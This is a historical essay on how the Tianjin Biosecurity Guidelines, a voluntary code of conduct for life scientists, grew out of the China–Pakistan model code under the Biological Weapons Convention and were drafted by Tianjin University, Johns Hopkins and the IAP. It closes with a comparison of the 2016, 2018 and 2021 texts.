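# How the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines Were Drafted, 2015–2021

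## The Chinese proposal for a scientists' code, 2015–2018

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists are ten voluntary principles meant to stop people from misusing biological research, above all to make weapons. Three institutions wrote them in the first half of 2021: Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy (the Tianjin center), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Johns Hopkins center) and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of more than 140 academies of science, medicine and engineering. *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021) traces the text to a draft code that China and Pakistan proposed to the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 2016.

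### The treaty and the turn to codes

The BWC bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975, and was the first multilateral disarmament treaty to ban a whole category of weapons. It had 173 member states by December 2015, according to UN Geneva's *Biological Weapons Convention Meeting of States Parties to Convene in Geneva* (2015). It has no way to check compliance, because a decade of talks on a protocol to strengthen it broke down in 2001. It also allows peaceful work with dangerous organisms, which is needed to make vaccines. The same experiment can serve medicine and help someone make a weapon, a problem that specialists call "dual use". Biosecurity refers to measures against deliberate harm, while biosafety refers to measures against accidents.

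About every five years, the treaty's member states hold a Review Conference to examine how it is working. The conference makes decisions by consensus, so a single state can block one. In the years between, experts usually meet in Geneva in the summer and the member states meet in December. Any state can submit a working paper to these meetings, but the paper binds nobody unless the meeting adopts it. The expert meetings have little power. Mackby (2018), in *Experts Debate Biological Weapons Challenges*, describes sessions in August 2018 that were so short that each chair could produce only a procedural report, with a personal summary to follow. Any further action had to wait for the Review Conference due in 2021.

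Codes of conduct came up after the failure of 2001, when states were looking for things they could still agree to discuss. *After COVID-19* (Whitby, Tang and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea from a British list of options in 2002 to the meetings of 2005, for which governments wrote 35 working papers on the subject. The case for codes rested partly on the argument, made by the United States that year, that no government can watch every scientist and every experiment. Some states had doubts from the start. Canada warned that a code fails if people can ignore it without consequences. Australia reported that many of its scientists in dual-use fields never considered that their work might help a weapons programme, and concluded that a code would change little unless scientists were taught about it. Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando, two researchers based in Britain, had just run seminars in university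 departments there and found little sign that the participants knew about the treaty at all.

In 2006, the Sixth Review Conference nonetheless recognised "the importance of codes of conduct and self-regulatory mechanisms in raising awareness" and called on states to support their development and adoption. China and Pakistan quoted this sentence ten years later to justify their proposal, although it recommended codes in general and not any particular text.

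### Three kinds of code, and two models

Part of the difficulty was that people meant different things by a code. In 2004 Rappert proposed a distinction that the Netherlands brought into the BWC discussions in 2008 and that participants have used since:

- An aspirational code sets out ideals, such as honesty or doing no harm, and relies on conscience.
- An educational (or advisory) code adds guidance on how to act on those ideals.
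- An enforceable code specifies acceptable conduct and usually ties it to the law, so that a breach has consequences.

Rappert worried that people with different kinds of code in mind would misunderstand one another. *Building and implementing a multi-level system of ethical code for biologists* (Xue, Shang and Zhang, 2021) still lists the mixture of types among the obstacles to putting codes into practice. An aspirational code is the obvious candidate for a body that works by consensus. Whitby and colleagues argue for this approach, with principles agreed in Geneva and each country free to write its own stricter rules.

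The Dutch experience suggests that an aspirational code may do little by itself. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences issued a biosecurity code in 2007, chiefly to raise awareness. In 2011, researchers in the Netherlands submitted a study for publication on how a highly pathogenic bird flu virus could spread through the air, and American biosecurity advisers objected. One of the young scientists involved later recalled that they had never imagined such a reaction. Whitby and colleagues blame the lack of education to back up the code. This is only one anecdote, but it fits what the seminars had found.

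Two existing texts offered patterns for a biologists' code. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* names both, beside the Chinese proposal, as inspiration for the Tianjin Guidelines. The older is the IAP's own Statement on Biosecurity, which the network issued on 7 November 2005, a month before that year's BWC meeting, with the science academies of more than 60 countries behind it. Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues (2022), in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, reproduce its five principles:

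- **Awareness:** scientists should consider the foreseeable consequences of their work and refuse research that can only do harm.
- **Safety and security:** those who handle pathogens or toxins should follow good laboratory procedures, whether or not the law requires them.
- **Education and information:** scientists should know, and teach, the rules against misuse.
- **Accountability:** anyone who learns of a violation of the BWC should raise it with the appropriate people or authorities.
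- **Oversight:** those who supervise research or evaluate projects and publications should promote the other principles and set an example.

The Hague Ethical Guidelines of 2015 do a similar job for chemists. Their eight headings are sustainability, education, awareness and engagement, ethics, safety and security, accountability, oversight, and exchange of information. They too are aspirational, but they had the advantage of a sponsor, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the chemical weapons treaty. The BWC has no such organisation, only a secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, whose funding was insecure enough in 2018 that Mackby reported appeals to member states to pay their contributions on time. A code for biologists would need endorsement from the member states or a sponsor from outside the treaty.

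### From working paper to agenda item, 2015–2017

China had already written about codes in *Oversight of Science, Education and Awareness Raising, Codes of Conduct* (2008), which described its laws on laboratories and the ethical rules of its academies and universities. In the Chinese-language history *全球生物安全治理中的科学家行为准则探究*, Xue Yang (薛, 2024), a law professor at the Tianjin center, notes that codes were no longer a separate focus of the Geneva meetings held between 2012 and 2015, and presents the Chinese proposal as an attempt to revive the subject.

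That proposal went to the December 2015 meeting of member states as a working paper calling for a "template" of a code for biological scientists. UNODA (2015), the United Nations disarmament office, lists it as submitted in Chinese by China alone. Pakistan later became a co-sponsor. The Johns Hopkins center later dated a joint draft code to 2015, but the 2015 paper only proposed that states develop a code. The draft followed in 2016.

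At a preparatory meeting in 2016, China and Pakistan asked for a full exchange of views on the template at the Eighth Review Conference. That November they submitted their *Proposal for the development of a model code of conduct* (2016) to the conference, with a nine-article draft attached (the 2016 model code). They argued that biotechnology was becoming easier to use and that researchers, who work at its front line, were also the main defence against its misuse. They asked the conference to put the model code on its agenda and on the agenda of the meetings to follow. They also asked it to take a decision on developing such a code or, failing that, to authorise the later meetings to discuss and approve one.

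Accounts of who wrote the draft differ a little. Tianjin University's *Widespread attention on draft of Code of Conduct for Biological Scientists* (2016) described a drafting group drawn mainly from the Tianjin center and a department of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, with advice from research institutes, universities and companies. Wang and colleagues, writing five years later, credit the Tianjin experts alone. The difference matters because Xue Yang presents the eventual Guidelines as rules that scientists made for themselves, but in 2016, at least, officials helped with both the drafting and the diplomacy. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it took two initiatives to the conference, the code and a regime for export controls and cooperation in biology.

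The university reported interest from Russia, the United States, Britain, Japan, Iran and others, but the conference did not adopt the Chinese text. According to Xue, Shang and Zhang, the conference agreed to encourage a culture of responsibility and the voluntary development of codes, which is not much more than states had said in 2006. Delegations also could not agree on a programme of work for the following years, so for the moment no later meeting had a mandate to consider the draft.

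That changed in December 2017, when Russia, Britain and the United States, the treaty's three depositaries, brokered a programme for 2018 to 2020. It created a two-day Meeting of Experts on science and technology each year (MX2). The meeting's topics included biosecurity education and work on a "voluntary model code of conduct" for biologists and other relevant staff, which was to be "adaptable to national requirements" (United Nations, 2019). This was the proposal's first solid gain, though such a code would not be enforceable. Meanwhile, the Tianjin center had registered with the BWC as a non-governmental organisation, with the foreign ministry's support, so it could speak at the meetings in its own name.

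### The Tianjin workshop and the revised draft, 2018

Before the first MX2, China's foreign ministry and the UN disarmament office held an international workshop on the code in Tianjin from 25 to 27 June 2018, with the Tianjin center as host. Tianjin University's *Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy of TJU hosted the international Workshop* (2018) reports more than 100 participants from more than 20 countries. They included people from Johns Hopkins, Stanford, Oxford and Bradford universities, the US National Academy of Sciences and the organisation behind the Hague Guidelines. Several Chinese ministries, including Defence, sent officials. Whitby and colleagues count 28 experts from 14 countries and six from international organisations, plus a large Chinese delegation. The headcounts are compatible if most of the 100 were Chinese, but the numbers of countries are harder to reconcile.

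The participants split into four groups and worked through six questions. Zhang (2018), in *Code of Conduct for Scientists in Life Sciences*, slides by the Tianjin center's director Weiwen Zhang, summarises their answers:

| Question | What the groups answered |
|---|---|
| Whom should the code address? | Individual life scientists, and managers at every step of research |
| What should its principles be? | Broadly those in the draft, with education and awareness-raising added |
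| What type should it be? | Aspirational, for countries and professions to adapt into advisory and enforceable codes |
| How should its backers promote it? | Through the 2018 BWC meetings, national academies, scientific associations or the IAP |
| What would sustain it? | Education, and regulatory oversight where necessary |
| How could anyone measure its effect? | With difficulty; states might report on it in the annual returns they already file under the treaty |

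Judging by these answers, the groups agreed on a good deal. *Tianjin University Holds a Side Event at 2018 BWC Experts Meeting*, a university news report by Sun (2018), also refers to the "consensus reached" in Tianjin. But Xue, Shang and Zhang wrote in 2021 that the workshop participants discussed the code's principles, audience and implementation at length and that "no unified consensus was reached". This is the same Weiwen Zhang who had summarised the groups' answers. The 2021 account does not specify where the disagreement lay. Participants probably settled on the kind of code they wanted and on some additions, but not on a text or a way to carry it out. The 2021 account deserves more weight than the news report because Xue, Shang and Zhang reported the lack of consensus even though they had good reason to present the workshop as a success.

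Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a Macedonian diplomat who was to chair the BWC's meeting of member states that December, suggested the name. He spoke at the start and end of the workshop. At the closing ceremony he thanked his hosts and suggested that the Chinese–Pakistani proposal be titled "Tianjin Code of Ethics for Biological Scientists". Wang and colleagues explain the suggestion as recognition for the organisation of the workshop and for the university's contribution. It was a compliment and committed no government to anything. Chemists already had guidelines named after a city, but the name still had some significance for China. Xue Yang calls the eventual Guidelines the first initiative in international biosecurity governance to be named after a Chinese place.

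The two governments were not yet using the name when MX2 met in Geneva on 9 and 10 August. UNODA (2018) still listed their revised paper as a proposal for "a model code of conduct for biological scientists". The draft now had ten articles, including new ones on education and training and on awareness, much as the Tianjin groups had asked. China and Pakistan had also made their requests more definite. They wanted states to keep talking until they agreed on the content, and then wanted the Ninth Review Conference, due in 2021, to approve the code and authorise work on putting it into practice.

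The Tianjin center argued for a code at a side event on 10 August, which drew nearly 90 people. Dando spoke there about education, and Koos van der Bruggen about the Dutch code. In *Developing Code of Conduct for Biology Scientists Under the Framework of Convention*, Xue Yang (2018) acknowledged a code's limits, citing the US government's biosecurity advisers, who said that a code "can make good people better" but will probably do almost nothing against deliberate malice.

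Mackby reports that many countries supported the proposal in the main meeting. In his own summary, the chair of MX2, Pedro Luiz Dalcero of Brazil, judged that a voluntary code and the assessment of biological risks offered the best prospects for an agreed result on science and technology in 2021. The decision still lay with a conference where any member state could block agreement. According to Sun, experts from Johns Hopkins and others congratulated the Tianjin group after the side event and said they hoped to stay in touch.

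## How three institutions wrote the text, 2019 to June 2021

### The Washington meeting of 2019

The Johns Hopkins and Tianjin centers held a joint meeting in a Washington hotel on 26 July 2019, less than a year after Johns Hopkins experts told the Tianjin group in Geneva that they hoped to stay in touch. The subject was synthetic biology, which means designing new biological parts and organisms or redesigning existing ones. The Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder, sponsored the work. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* (2019), the published record of the meeting, reports more than 100 attendees, with speakers from China, Europe and the United States.

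The scientists' code was a minor topic. Youhai Sun, dean of Tianjin University's law school, mentioned it in a survey of China's biosecurity measures. Sun conceded that China needed to enforce its rules better, and pointed out that the 2018 genetic alteration of two human embryos had bypassed them. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, the diplomat who had suggested naming the code after Tianjin, argued for developing codes of all three kinds, from aspirational to enforceable. In their overall findings, the organizers cited the Chinese–Pakistani draft as an example of existing work on governance and added that more was needed. They did not recommend adopting or rewriting the draft.

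Chinese and US officials spoke on the same panel as Gjorgjinski. Xiaodong Lyu, of the disarmament department in China's foreign ministry, called current international collaboration unsatisfactory. Christopher Park, of the US State Department's Office of Biological Policy, argued that frameworks like the BWC were not enough to deal with the new risks and that the world needed new "guardrails, principles, tools, and guidelines". A set of voluntary principles would fit what Park called for, though he was not talking about the Chinese draft.

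Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins center, told the Xinhua news agency, "It will be a longer-term dialogue" (CGTN published the report as *U.S., Chinese scientists call for collaboration to ensure biosafety, biosecurity*). The participants agreed that a second session would be useful, and the organizers tentatively planned it for China in 2020. The second session probably never took place. None of the three institutions mentions it in its later accounts of how the Guidelines came about, and the pandemic also disrupted the treaty's schedule. UNODA records that member states postponed the 2020 expert meetings to late summer 2021.

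A timeline in the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) leaflet *How to prevent misuse of bioscience research* (2022) lists the joint workshops of all three institutions under 2019–2020. But the IAP's July 2021 news report, *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, gives exact dates for two workshops in April and May 2021. The leaflet's dates are most likely a mistake, and in any case the leaflet does not mention a meeting in China.

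The two centers may have known each other for longer than this. *Amid tensions over Covid-19 origins, China and the world need to cooperate*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post by Zha Daojiong, a professor of international studies at Peking University, traces their collaboration to 2012 and says both governments supported it, but gives no details. The earliest contact on record is the Tianjin workshop of June 2018, which people from Johns Hopkins attended, and the stated aim of the Washington meeting a year later was to "begin a dialogue". Xue Yang, the Tianjin law professor, thanks Zha for guidance on the 2024 history of the Guidelines but does not repeat the 2012 date, writing instead that the two centers first cooperated, on biosecurity education among other things, as non-governmental organisations registered with the BWC. Individual scientists at the two universities may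 well have worked together in 2012, but nothing supports a partnership on biosecurity codes that early. Zha also had a reason to stress a long history, because the piece was meant to allay suspicion that the Guidelines were a Beijing scheme.

### From first drafts to an agreed text

Work on the new text began around the turn of 2021. Eva Yin's news item for Tianjin University, *Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University Join Hands to Develop Tianjin Biosecurity*, dates the start to the end of 2020. Wang and colleagues, also from Tianjin, say January 2021, as does Bugos (2021) in the *Arms Control Today* report *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. The IAP dates the cooperation to the years after 2018, "and especially since January 2021". These dates would be consistent if the partners made their arrangements late in 2020 and started drafting in the new year.

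The partners describe the task differently. Tianjin University and the IAP describe a revision of the 2016 model code, and the IAP writes of adapting "the China-Pakistan document into a set of guiding principles". The Americans describe a new text with several sources. *Developing Ethical Guidelines for Practitioners in the Life Sciences*, a conference poster by Gronvall, Cicero and colleagues, lists the Chinese–Pakistani proposal as one of three inspirations. Each side had an interest in its version. China had spent five years promoting its draft, while an American center would find it easier to recommend an international text than a Chinese one. The wording of the two codes is better evidence than either description.

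Representatives of the three institutions wrote successive drafts in the first months of 2021. They then took the text to outside experts, in two online workshops about seven weeks apart:

- **8 April.** According to the Johns Hopkins center's slides on the process, 21 biological scientists and experts on the governance of research attended. They discussed the "foundational elements" of the Guidelines and sent in written comments.
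- **26 May.** The participants met again to agree on the text. The IAP adds that the experts also gave advice, over the two sessions, on how to spread the finished document.

The drafters reached agreement on 26 May, about five months after the first drafts, and finished the text in June. The governments had been discussing the Chinese proposal since 2015 without adopting anything. The drafters had a somewhat easier task, because they needed the consent of only three institutions and about 20 invited experts, none of whom was committing a government.

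It is hard to tell how much the experts changed the text. In *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (2022), Gronvall, Wang and colleagues, who include members of all three teams, write that the organizers revised the text in response to feedback. They thank the workshop participants as a group but do not name them or give an example of a change. The only outside experts whom the IAP identifies belonged to its own Biosecurity Working Group. China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2021), a working paper submitted to the BWC in August 2021, says that the scientists came from both universities and industry. In April 2022, specialists from Mexico, the Philippines, China and a European research institute spoke about their experience with the Guidelines at an online event, InterAcademy Partnership's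 *Biosecurity for All* (2022). Some of them may have attended the workshops, but the announcement does not say so. Without a list of names, outsiders cannot judge how independent the experts were of the organizers.

Members of the Tianjin and Johns Hopkins teams first presented the text to BWC delegates on 29 June 2021. The Johns Hopkins center places this joint presentation at the treaty's Meeting of Experts, but that meeting, MX2, did not convene until 1 September. The June event was a webinar on the same subjects, part of a second series that the treaty's office-holders and secretariat organised at the request of member states, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC webinar on Review of Developments in the Field of Science*. The webinars were for informal discussion, so no delegation had to take a position on the Guidelines or was bound by its comments. Wang and colleagues, describing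 the reception of their own work, report "very positive feedback" from the participants. They still call the text a draft at this point, presumably because the IAP did not formally approve it until the following week.

### How many countries took part

The organizers and the Chinese government have published several different figures for the breadth of the consultation:

| Source | What the figure describes | People | Countries | Continents |
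|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins center, slides | Workshop of 8 April | 21 | 15 | 5 |
| Johns Hopkins center, project page | Both workshops | Over 20 | 15 | 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Both workshops | More than 20 | 16 | 4 |
| China and Pakistan | Both workshops | Not given | Not given | 4 |
| Gronvall and colleagues, poster | Both workshops | Not given | 21 | 6 |
| Gronvall and colleagues, article | Feedback during the drafting | Not given | More than 20 | 6 |
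| Yin | Work on the Guidelines | Not given | 21 | Not given |

The project page in the second row is the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics*. Some of the differences are small and could have simple explanations. One more country may have joined for the second workshop, or Wang and colleagues may have counted an organizer's country that the Americans left out. The Johns Hopkins center gives both four and five continents for the same 15 countries, possibly because it sometimes counted North and South America separately.

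The gap between 15 or 16 countries and 21 is harder to explain. The larger figure may be a slip. The number 21 is also given for the people at the April workshop, and "21 scientists from 15 countries" could easily have become "scientists from 21 countries". If so, China's ambassador to the United Nations repeated the mistake in a letter to the Secretary-General on 23 September 2021. Alternatively, the larger figure may include people who commented on drafts without attending a workshop. The 2022 article fits this reading, since it refers to feedback "during the drafting process" and not only at the workshops. The figure of six continents also fits, since it would normally require someone from Australia or the Pacific and cannot come from confusing people with countries. The poster fits badly, because it gives 21 as the number of countries represented at the two workshops. Only a list of participants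 could show which explanation is right.

*Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines to ensure a safe and sound biotechnology development*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, gives the number of discussions as "more than 30 rounds", and Xue Yang repeats the figure. The South China Morning Post gives it as "dozens". The Johns Hopkins center and the IAP mention only the two workshops. The 30 rounds must therefore include something smaller than a meeting of scientists from 20 countries, such as calls between the three teams or exchanges of drafts. Xue Yang describes consultations at several levels, among the three institutions and with the outside scientists. Thirty rounds in the first half of 2021 would be slightly more than one a week, a believable pace for three teams writing a document together. The count might also include the discussions of 2018 and earlier.

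### The people who did the work

At Johns Hopkins, Gigi Gronvall led a team of four that included Marc Trotochaud, Kelsey Lane Warmbrod and Anita Cicero, the center's deputy director. The other three had also been on the project team for the 2019 Washington meeting.

It is less clear who did what at Tianjin. Weiwen Zhang, the center's director and a professor of synthetic biology, had been involved throughout, from the 2018 workshop to the opening remarks in Washington. Jie Song, the center's office chief, had helped to organise the 2019 meeting. Leifan Wang and Xue Yang came from the law school. Wang was lead author on the center's short 2021 article on the Guidelines, for which Song handled the administration and Zhang the funding and supervision. Those roles may not match who drafted what in the Guidelines themselves. The joint article of 2022 calls for the same caution, because a long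 author list may reflect seniority as much as drafting. Nine of its 14 authors had posts at Tianjin University, three at Johns Hopkins and two at the IAP. The nine include Sun and Yingjin Yuan, who was a vice president of the university in 2019.

The IAP gives more detail about what its own people did. Peter McGrath, its coordinator, played "a key role in drafting and editing elements of the text" and helped plan the workshops. M. Iqbal Parker, a South African biochemist on its Biosecurity Working Group, took an active part in drafting and review. Ann Arvin, the group's chair, and other members attended both workshops.

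The IAP's own coordinator helped write the text, which makes the IAP a co-author, though official Chinese descriptions can obscure this. In the letter to the Secretary-General, the ambassador names Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins center as the developers and the IAP only as the body that endorsed the result. A reader of the letter would take the IAP for an independent reviewer.

### The part of the two governments

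Both governments supported the work. The Johns Hopkins center acknowledges support from the Office of Foreign Consequence Management at the US State Department, so the American share of the drafting had government backing, although a private funder had sponsored the 2019 meeting. Wang and colleagues credit the State Department and China's foreign ministry equally with supporting the Guidelines. They also acknowledge two grants from China's National Key Research and Development Program, a state research fund, but these supported their article and may not have paid for any of the drafting. The IAP describes the three institutions as working "in close liaison" with both ministries. None of the partners explains what the liaison involved, so it is unclear whether officials commented on drafts or only received reports.

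The State Department supported the project while doubting China's compliance with the BWC. Bugos reports that in April 2021, the month of the first workshop, the department wrote in its annual report on compliance with arms control agreements that China had "engaged in activities that raise concerns with regard to its obligations" under the convention. It pointed to toxin research at Chinese military medical institutions that could have both peaceful and hostile uses, and kept the details classified. The department could consistently back a code for scientists while doubting a government's compliance, because the code does nothing to verify what states do. But its doubts help explain why the project paired two university centers. American officials would have found it awkward to write biosecurity principles jointly with the Chinese government that spring, and could more easily support an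 American university center that was doing so with a Chinese one.

Diplomats call such an arrangement a Track II dialogue, in which non-government experts from two countries discuss matters that their governments also care about. The organizers rarely describe their work this way in English. Wang and colleagues describe the Guidelines as "formulated and endorsed by the international scientific community", and in the 2022 article Gronvall and colleagues credit an international group of scientists with designing them.

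Xue Yang, writing in Chinese for a journal of international politics, gives Beijing a much larger role. In this account, China saw how strongly Western research institutes shape biosecurity policy and decided to build up one of its own. It helped the Tianjin center register with the BWC, entrusted the center with the 2016 draft, and guided it in setting up a Track II dialogue with Johns Hopkins, which Xue Yang describes as having considerable influence on American biosecurity decisions. Although relations between the two countries were poor, Xue Yang writes that they kept a tacit understanding on biosecurity and used the two centers to pass messages and work out differences. The IAP joined partly to represent scientists more widely and partly to stand between the two sides and balance their different ideas of how to govern biosecurity.

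Xue Yang explains that China did not have government bodies draft the rules because it wanted to avoid playing up the leading role of states. In the same article, Xue Yang insists that scientists made the Guidelines for themselves, but also says that China used the negotiations to put its own positions and values into them. These two claims are in tension. If a government chose the institution, guided it to its foreign partner and hoped to see its own values in the text, the process was not the scientists' alone, even if they wrote every word.

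Xue Yang worked at the Tianjin center, signed the joint article of 2022 and was well placed to know how the dialogue began. The panel in Washington, with an official from each government, also fits the description of a channel that both governments were watching. But Xue Yang's article was written to present the Guidelines as a public good that China has supplied to the world, which is a reason to overstate Beijing's role. The American and IAP writers had the opposite incentive, since a code for scientists is more persuasive if scientists seem to have written it unprompted. The accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact, as all the partners acknowledge that the ministries were involved. Xue Yang adds the claim that Beijing took the initiative in bringing the two centers together, and nobody on the American side has published a matching account of how Johns Hopkins came to join. Even if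 this claim is right, it does not show that Beijing controlled the wording, which Johns Hopkins and the IAP also had to accept.

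## What the drafters changed: the 2016 code and the 2021 Guidelines compared

The wording of the Guidelines supports both accounts of their origin, as a revision of the 2016 Chinese–Pakistani model code and as a new text with several sources. The 2021 drafters kept nearly all the code's topics but rewrote nearly every sentence, taking some of the new phrases from the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists.

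China and Pakistan submitted a revised version of the code in August 2018, before the 2021 Guidelines. *Towards an Aspirational (Ethical) Code under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Dando, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2021) reprints that version in full. Anyone who compares only the 2016 and 2021 texts will credit the later drafters with changes that the two governments had already made. The numbers in the table are article numbers.

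| Subject | 2016 model code | August 2018 revision | 2021 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 1: Respect life, dignity, human rights and social ethics; protect the environment | 1: Same, plus the duty to obey the law | 1: Respect life and social ethics; use biology for peaceful purposes; guard against malicious misuse |
| Law | 2: Obey the law; do not evade regulation | Moved to article 1 | 2: Know and obey domestic and international law, including the ban on biological weapons; help to improve legislation |
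| Integrity | 3: Be rigorous; weigh the ethical risks of controversial research | 2: Much the same | 3: Prevent misconduct; know that biology can serve to develop weapons |
| Research subjects | 4: Respect humans and other organisms; guarantee privacy and informed consent | 3: Same | 4: Protect the welfare of human and non-human participants |
| Managing research | 5: Assess risks; prepare emergency plans; supervise the whole process | 4: Much the same | 5: Consider biosecurity at every stage; set up oversight; build a culture of safety and security |
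| Publication | 6: Balance security and freedom; "restrain or stop" the spread of risky results | 5: Same, but "limit or prohibit" | 7: "Strike a balance" between benefit and harm |
| The public | 7: Popularise biology; calm panic; oppose invented stories | 6: Much the same | 8: Encourage understanding; answer concerns; advocate peaceful uses |
| Institutions | 8: Monitor research in real time; set up independent risk review committees; improve the "censorship mechanism" | 7: Same, but "evaluation mechanism" | 9: Prevent harmful use of facilities and expertise; monitor and reduce risks; train scientists |
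| Education | None | 8: New article | 6: Train staff at all levels; give scientists regular ethics training |
| Awareness of misuse | None | 9: New article | Spread over several Guidelines |
| International work | 9: Share scientific results within a UN framework | 10: Share scientific results | 10: Share good practice in biosecurity; help against threats |

The 2016 wording comes from the unofficial English translation that China and Pakistan attached to their Chinese text, and the 2021 wording comes from the version that China's ambassador sent to the United Nations.

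### What the 2018 revision already contained

The 2018 and 2021 texts both have ten articles, but the 2021 drafters restored a separate article on the law and spread the 2018 material on awareness among the others.

The 2016 code had no article on education, but the 2018 text did. That article gave professional associations a part in training and encouraged biologists to talk to "social scientists, philosophers and anthropologists" about the implications of their work. The 2021 drafters kept both ideas, added regular ethics training, and in Guideline 9 made institutions responsible for a training system. They left out a line from 2018 about raising public awareness of the BWC.

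The borrowing from the chemists also began in 2018, when China and Pakistan took over the Hague heading "Awareness and engagement" and much of the sense of the passage under it. The 2021 drafters went further, as some of the matching phrases show:

| Hague Guidelines (2015) | Tianjin Guidelines (2021) |
|---|---|
| "aware of the multiple uses of chemicals" | "aware of the multiple applications of biological sciences" |
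| "scientific knowledge, tools and technologies" | "biological knowledge, tools and technologies" |
| "illegal, harmful or destructive purposes" | "illegal, harmful or malicious purposes" |
| "apply the highest ethical standards" | "apply the highest ethical standards" |

Dando and colleagues recommended this kind of borrowing in the first half of 2021 because scientists had already accepted the Hague wording. They also wanted a short statement of purpose at the start and articles addressed directly to the individual scientist. The Guidelines have both. Nine of the ten articles open with scientists as the subject, whereas most of the 2016 articles are commands with no stated subject. But the drafters did not put education straight after ethics, as Dando and colleagues advised, or shorten the text. One of the four advisers, Lijun Shang, wrote another article that year with Weiwen Zhang and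 Xue Yang of the Tianjin center, so the advice may have reached the drafters, but there is no evidence that it influenced them.

The drafts of early 2021 and the experts' written comments are not public. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) announced that the recording and slides of the June 2021 webinar were available online, but the webinar took place a month after the partners had agreed on the text. Nobody outside the process can trace a particular change to Tianjin, Johns Hopkins, the IAP or an invited expert. Some changes may date from 2019 or 2020, before the three institutions began drafting together.

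### Softer duties for more people

The 2016 model code stated that bio-scientists and other relevant personnel "shall follow" its articles. The 2018 version partly softened this by having states recommend that scientists and institutions "shall follow" the code. The 2021 Guidelines mostly used "should", and said only that scientists "are encouraged" to take part in international cooperation and help with legislation.

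Some of this softening exists only in English. The 2016 Chinese text uses 应当, which translators of Chinese laws usually render as "shall". The official 2021 Chinese text uses 应, a shorter form of the same word, and a Chinese reader would notice little difference. The change in the preamble is clearer. There the drafters encourage scientists, institutions and governments to incorporate "elements" of the Guidelines into their own rules, so an institution can adopt only the parts that suit it.

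The drafters softened the duties but spelled out who counts as a scientist. According to the Johns Hopkins center, the Guidelines define "scientists" as practitioners whose work includes biological science, including people who fund research, teach, plan or manage projects, disseminate results or oversee the work, in public bodies or private companies. A grant officer or a laboratory manager could thus be a "scientist". The 2016 phrase "all the relevant personnel" may have covered the same people, but they had to work that out for themselves. The definition is a footnote in the official Chinese text. The version that China's ambassador circulated at the United Nations omits it, so readers of that version will probably take "scientists" in the ordinary, narrower sense.

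The drafters also referred to biological weapons more directly. The 2016 code mentioned them in its introduction but in none of its nine articles. The 2018 articles referred to the Convention and to dual-use research, but not to the weapons themselves. In the 2021 text, Guideline 2 includes the prohibition of biological weapons among the rules that scientists should know, and under Guideline 3 they should be aware that their science could help to develop such weapons.

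This matters more when institutions may pick elements from a text. A university that copied only the 2016 articles would have had a general code of research ethics that gave its staff little indication that weapons were the concern. *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) state, however, that a code "need not mention chemical weapons" to support the basic goals. The case for naming the weapons seems stronger for biologists, since Australia reported that many scientists in dual-use fields had never considered the possibility that their work could contribute to weapons.

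### The rule on publication

The largest substantive change concerns research that people could abuse once it is published. Two articles of the 2016 code dealt with this. Article 6 called for a balance between public security and "the freedom of research and speech", and for scientists to "restrain or stop" the spread of results that non-state actors might abuse or that might threaten public health. Article 8 called on institutions to improve their "censorship mechanism" for publications.

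"Censorship" is probably too strong a translation of 审核制度, which means a system for examining and approving something and can describe an ordinary internal review of manuscripts. In 2018 China and Pakistan replaced the English word with "evaluation mechanism". The translation of article 6 was, if anything, too mild. The Chinese, 限制或禁止, means "restrict or prohibit", and the 2018 English has "limit or prohibit". So the two governments removed the word most likely to alarm foreign readers but kept the ban. A review system with a harmless name still has real power if its reviewers are also supposed to prohibit some results.

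The 2021 text omits the ban. Under Guideline 7, scientists and scientific journals should "strike a balance" between maximizing benefits and minimizing harm when they disseminate findings. The English phrase was already in the 2018 revision, and the idea of a balance was in the 2016 code. The earlier codes weighed freedom of research and speech against public security. The drafters changed both sides of that balance and removed the mention of this freedom. They also dropped the reference to non-state actors, so the rule now covers deliberate misuse by anyone, including a government.

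The two texts would treat a study like the 2011 Dutch one on airborne bird flu differently. Under the 2016 code, a review committee that thought terrorists could use the method would have had to restrict or block the paper. Under the Guidelines, the authors and the journal would weigh its value for surveillance and vaccines against the risk, and might publish it whole or with some details removed. Under Guideline 9, institutions should monitor and reduce risks in dissemination, but the Guidelines set no threshold for withholding a result and give nobody the final decision. The 2016 rule was clearer about the outcome, though it also didn't specify how likely the abuse had to be. Applied strictly, it could have held back a good deal of useful work on pathogens.

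The stricter view persisted in Tianjin. In an article submitted in September 2021, two months after the IAP endorsed the Guidelines, Xue, Shang and Zhang, two of whom worked at the Tianjin center, assign publishers a responsibility to "restrict or prohibit" the dissemination of research that states or others could abuse. Their position makes it a little more likely that one of the other partners or an outside expert asked for the softer rule, but Tianjin's drafters may have proposed it themselves to secure agreement.

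### What became less specific

The 2021 Guidelines replaced several other specific requirements with general ones. The 2016 code guaranteed the privacy and informed consent of human subjects and required scientists to protect human rights. It also required institutions to set up independent risk review committees, with scholars from the relevant fields, and to monitor research in real time. The 2018 revision kept all of these provisions. Under Guideline 4, scientists should protect the "welfare" of research participants and apply the highest ethical standards. Guidelines 5 and 9 call for oversight mechanisms without specifying their form.

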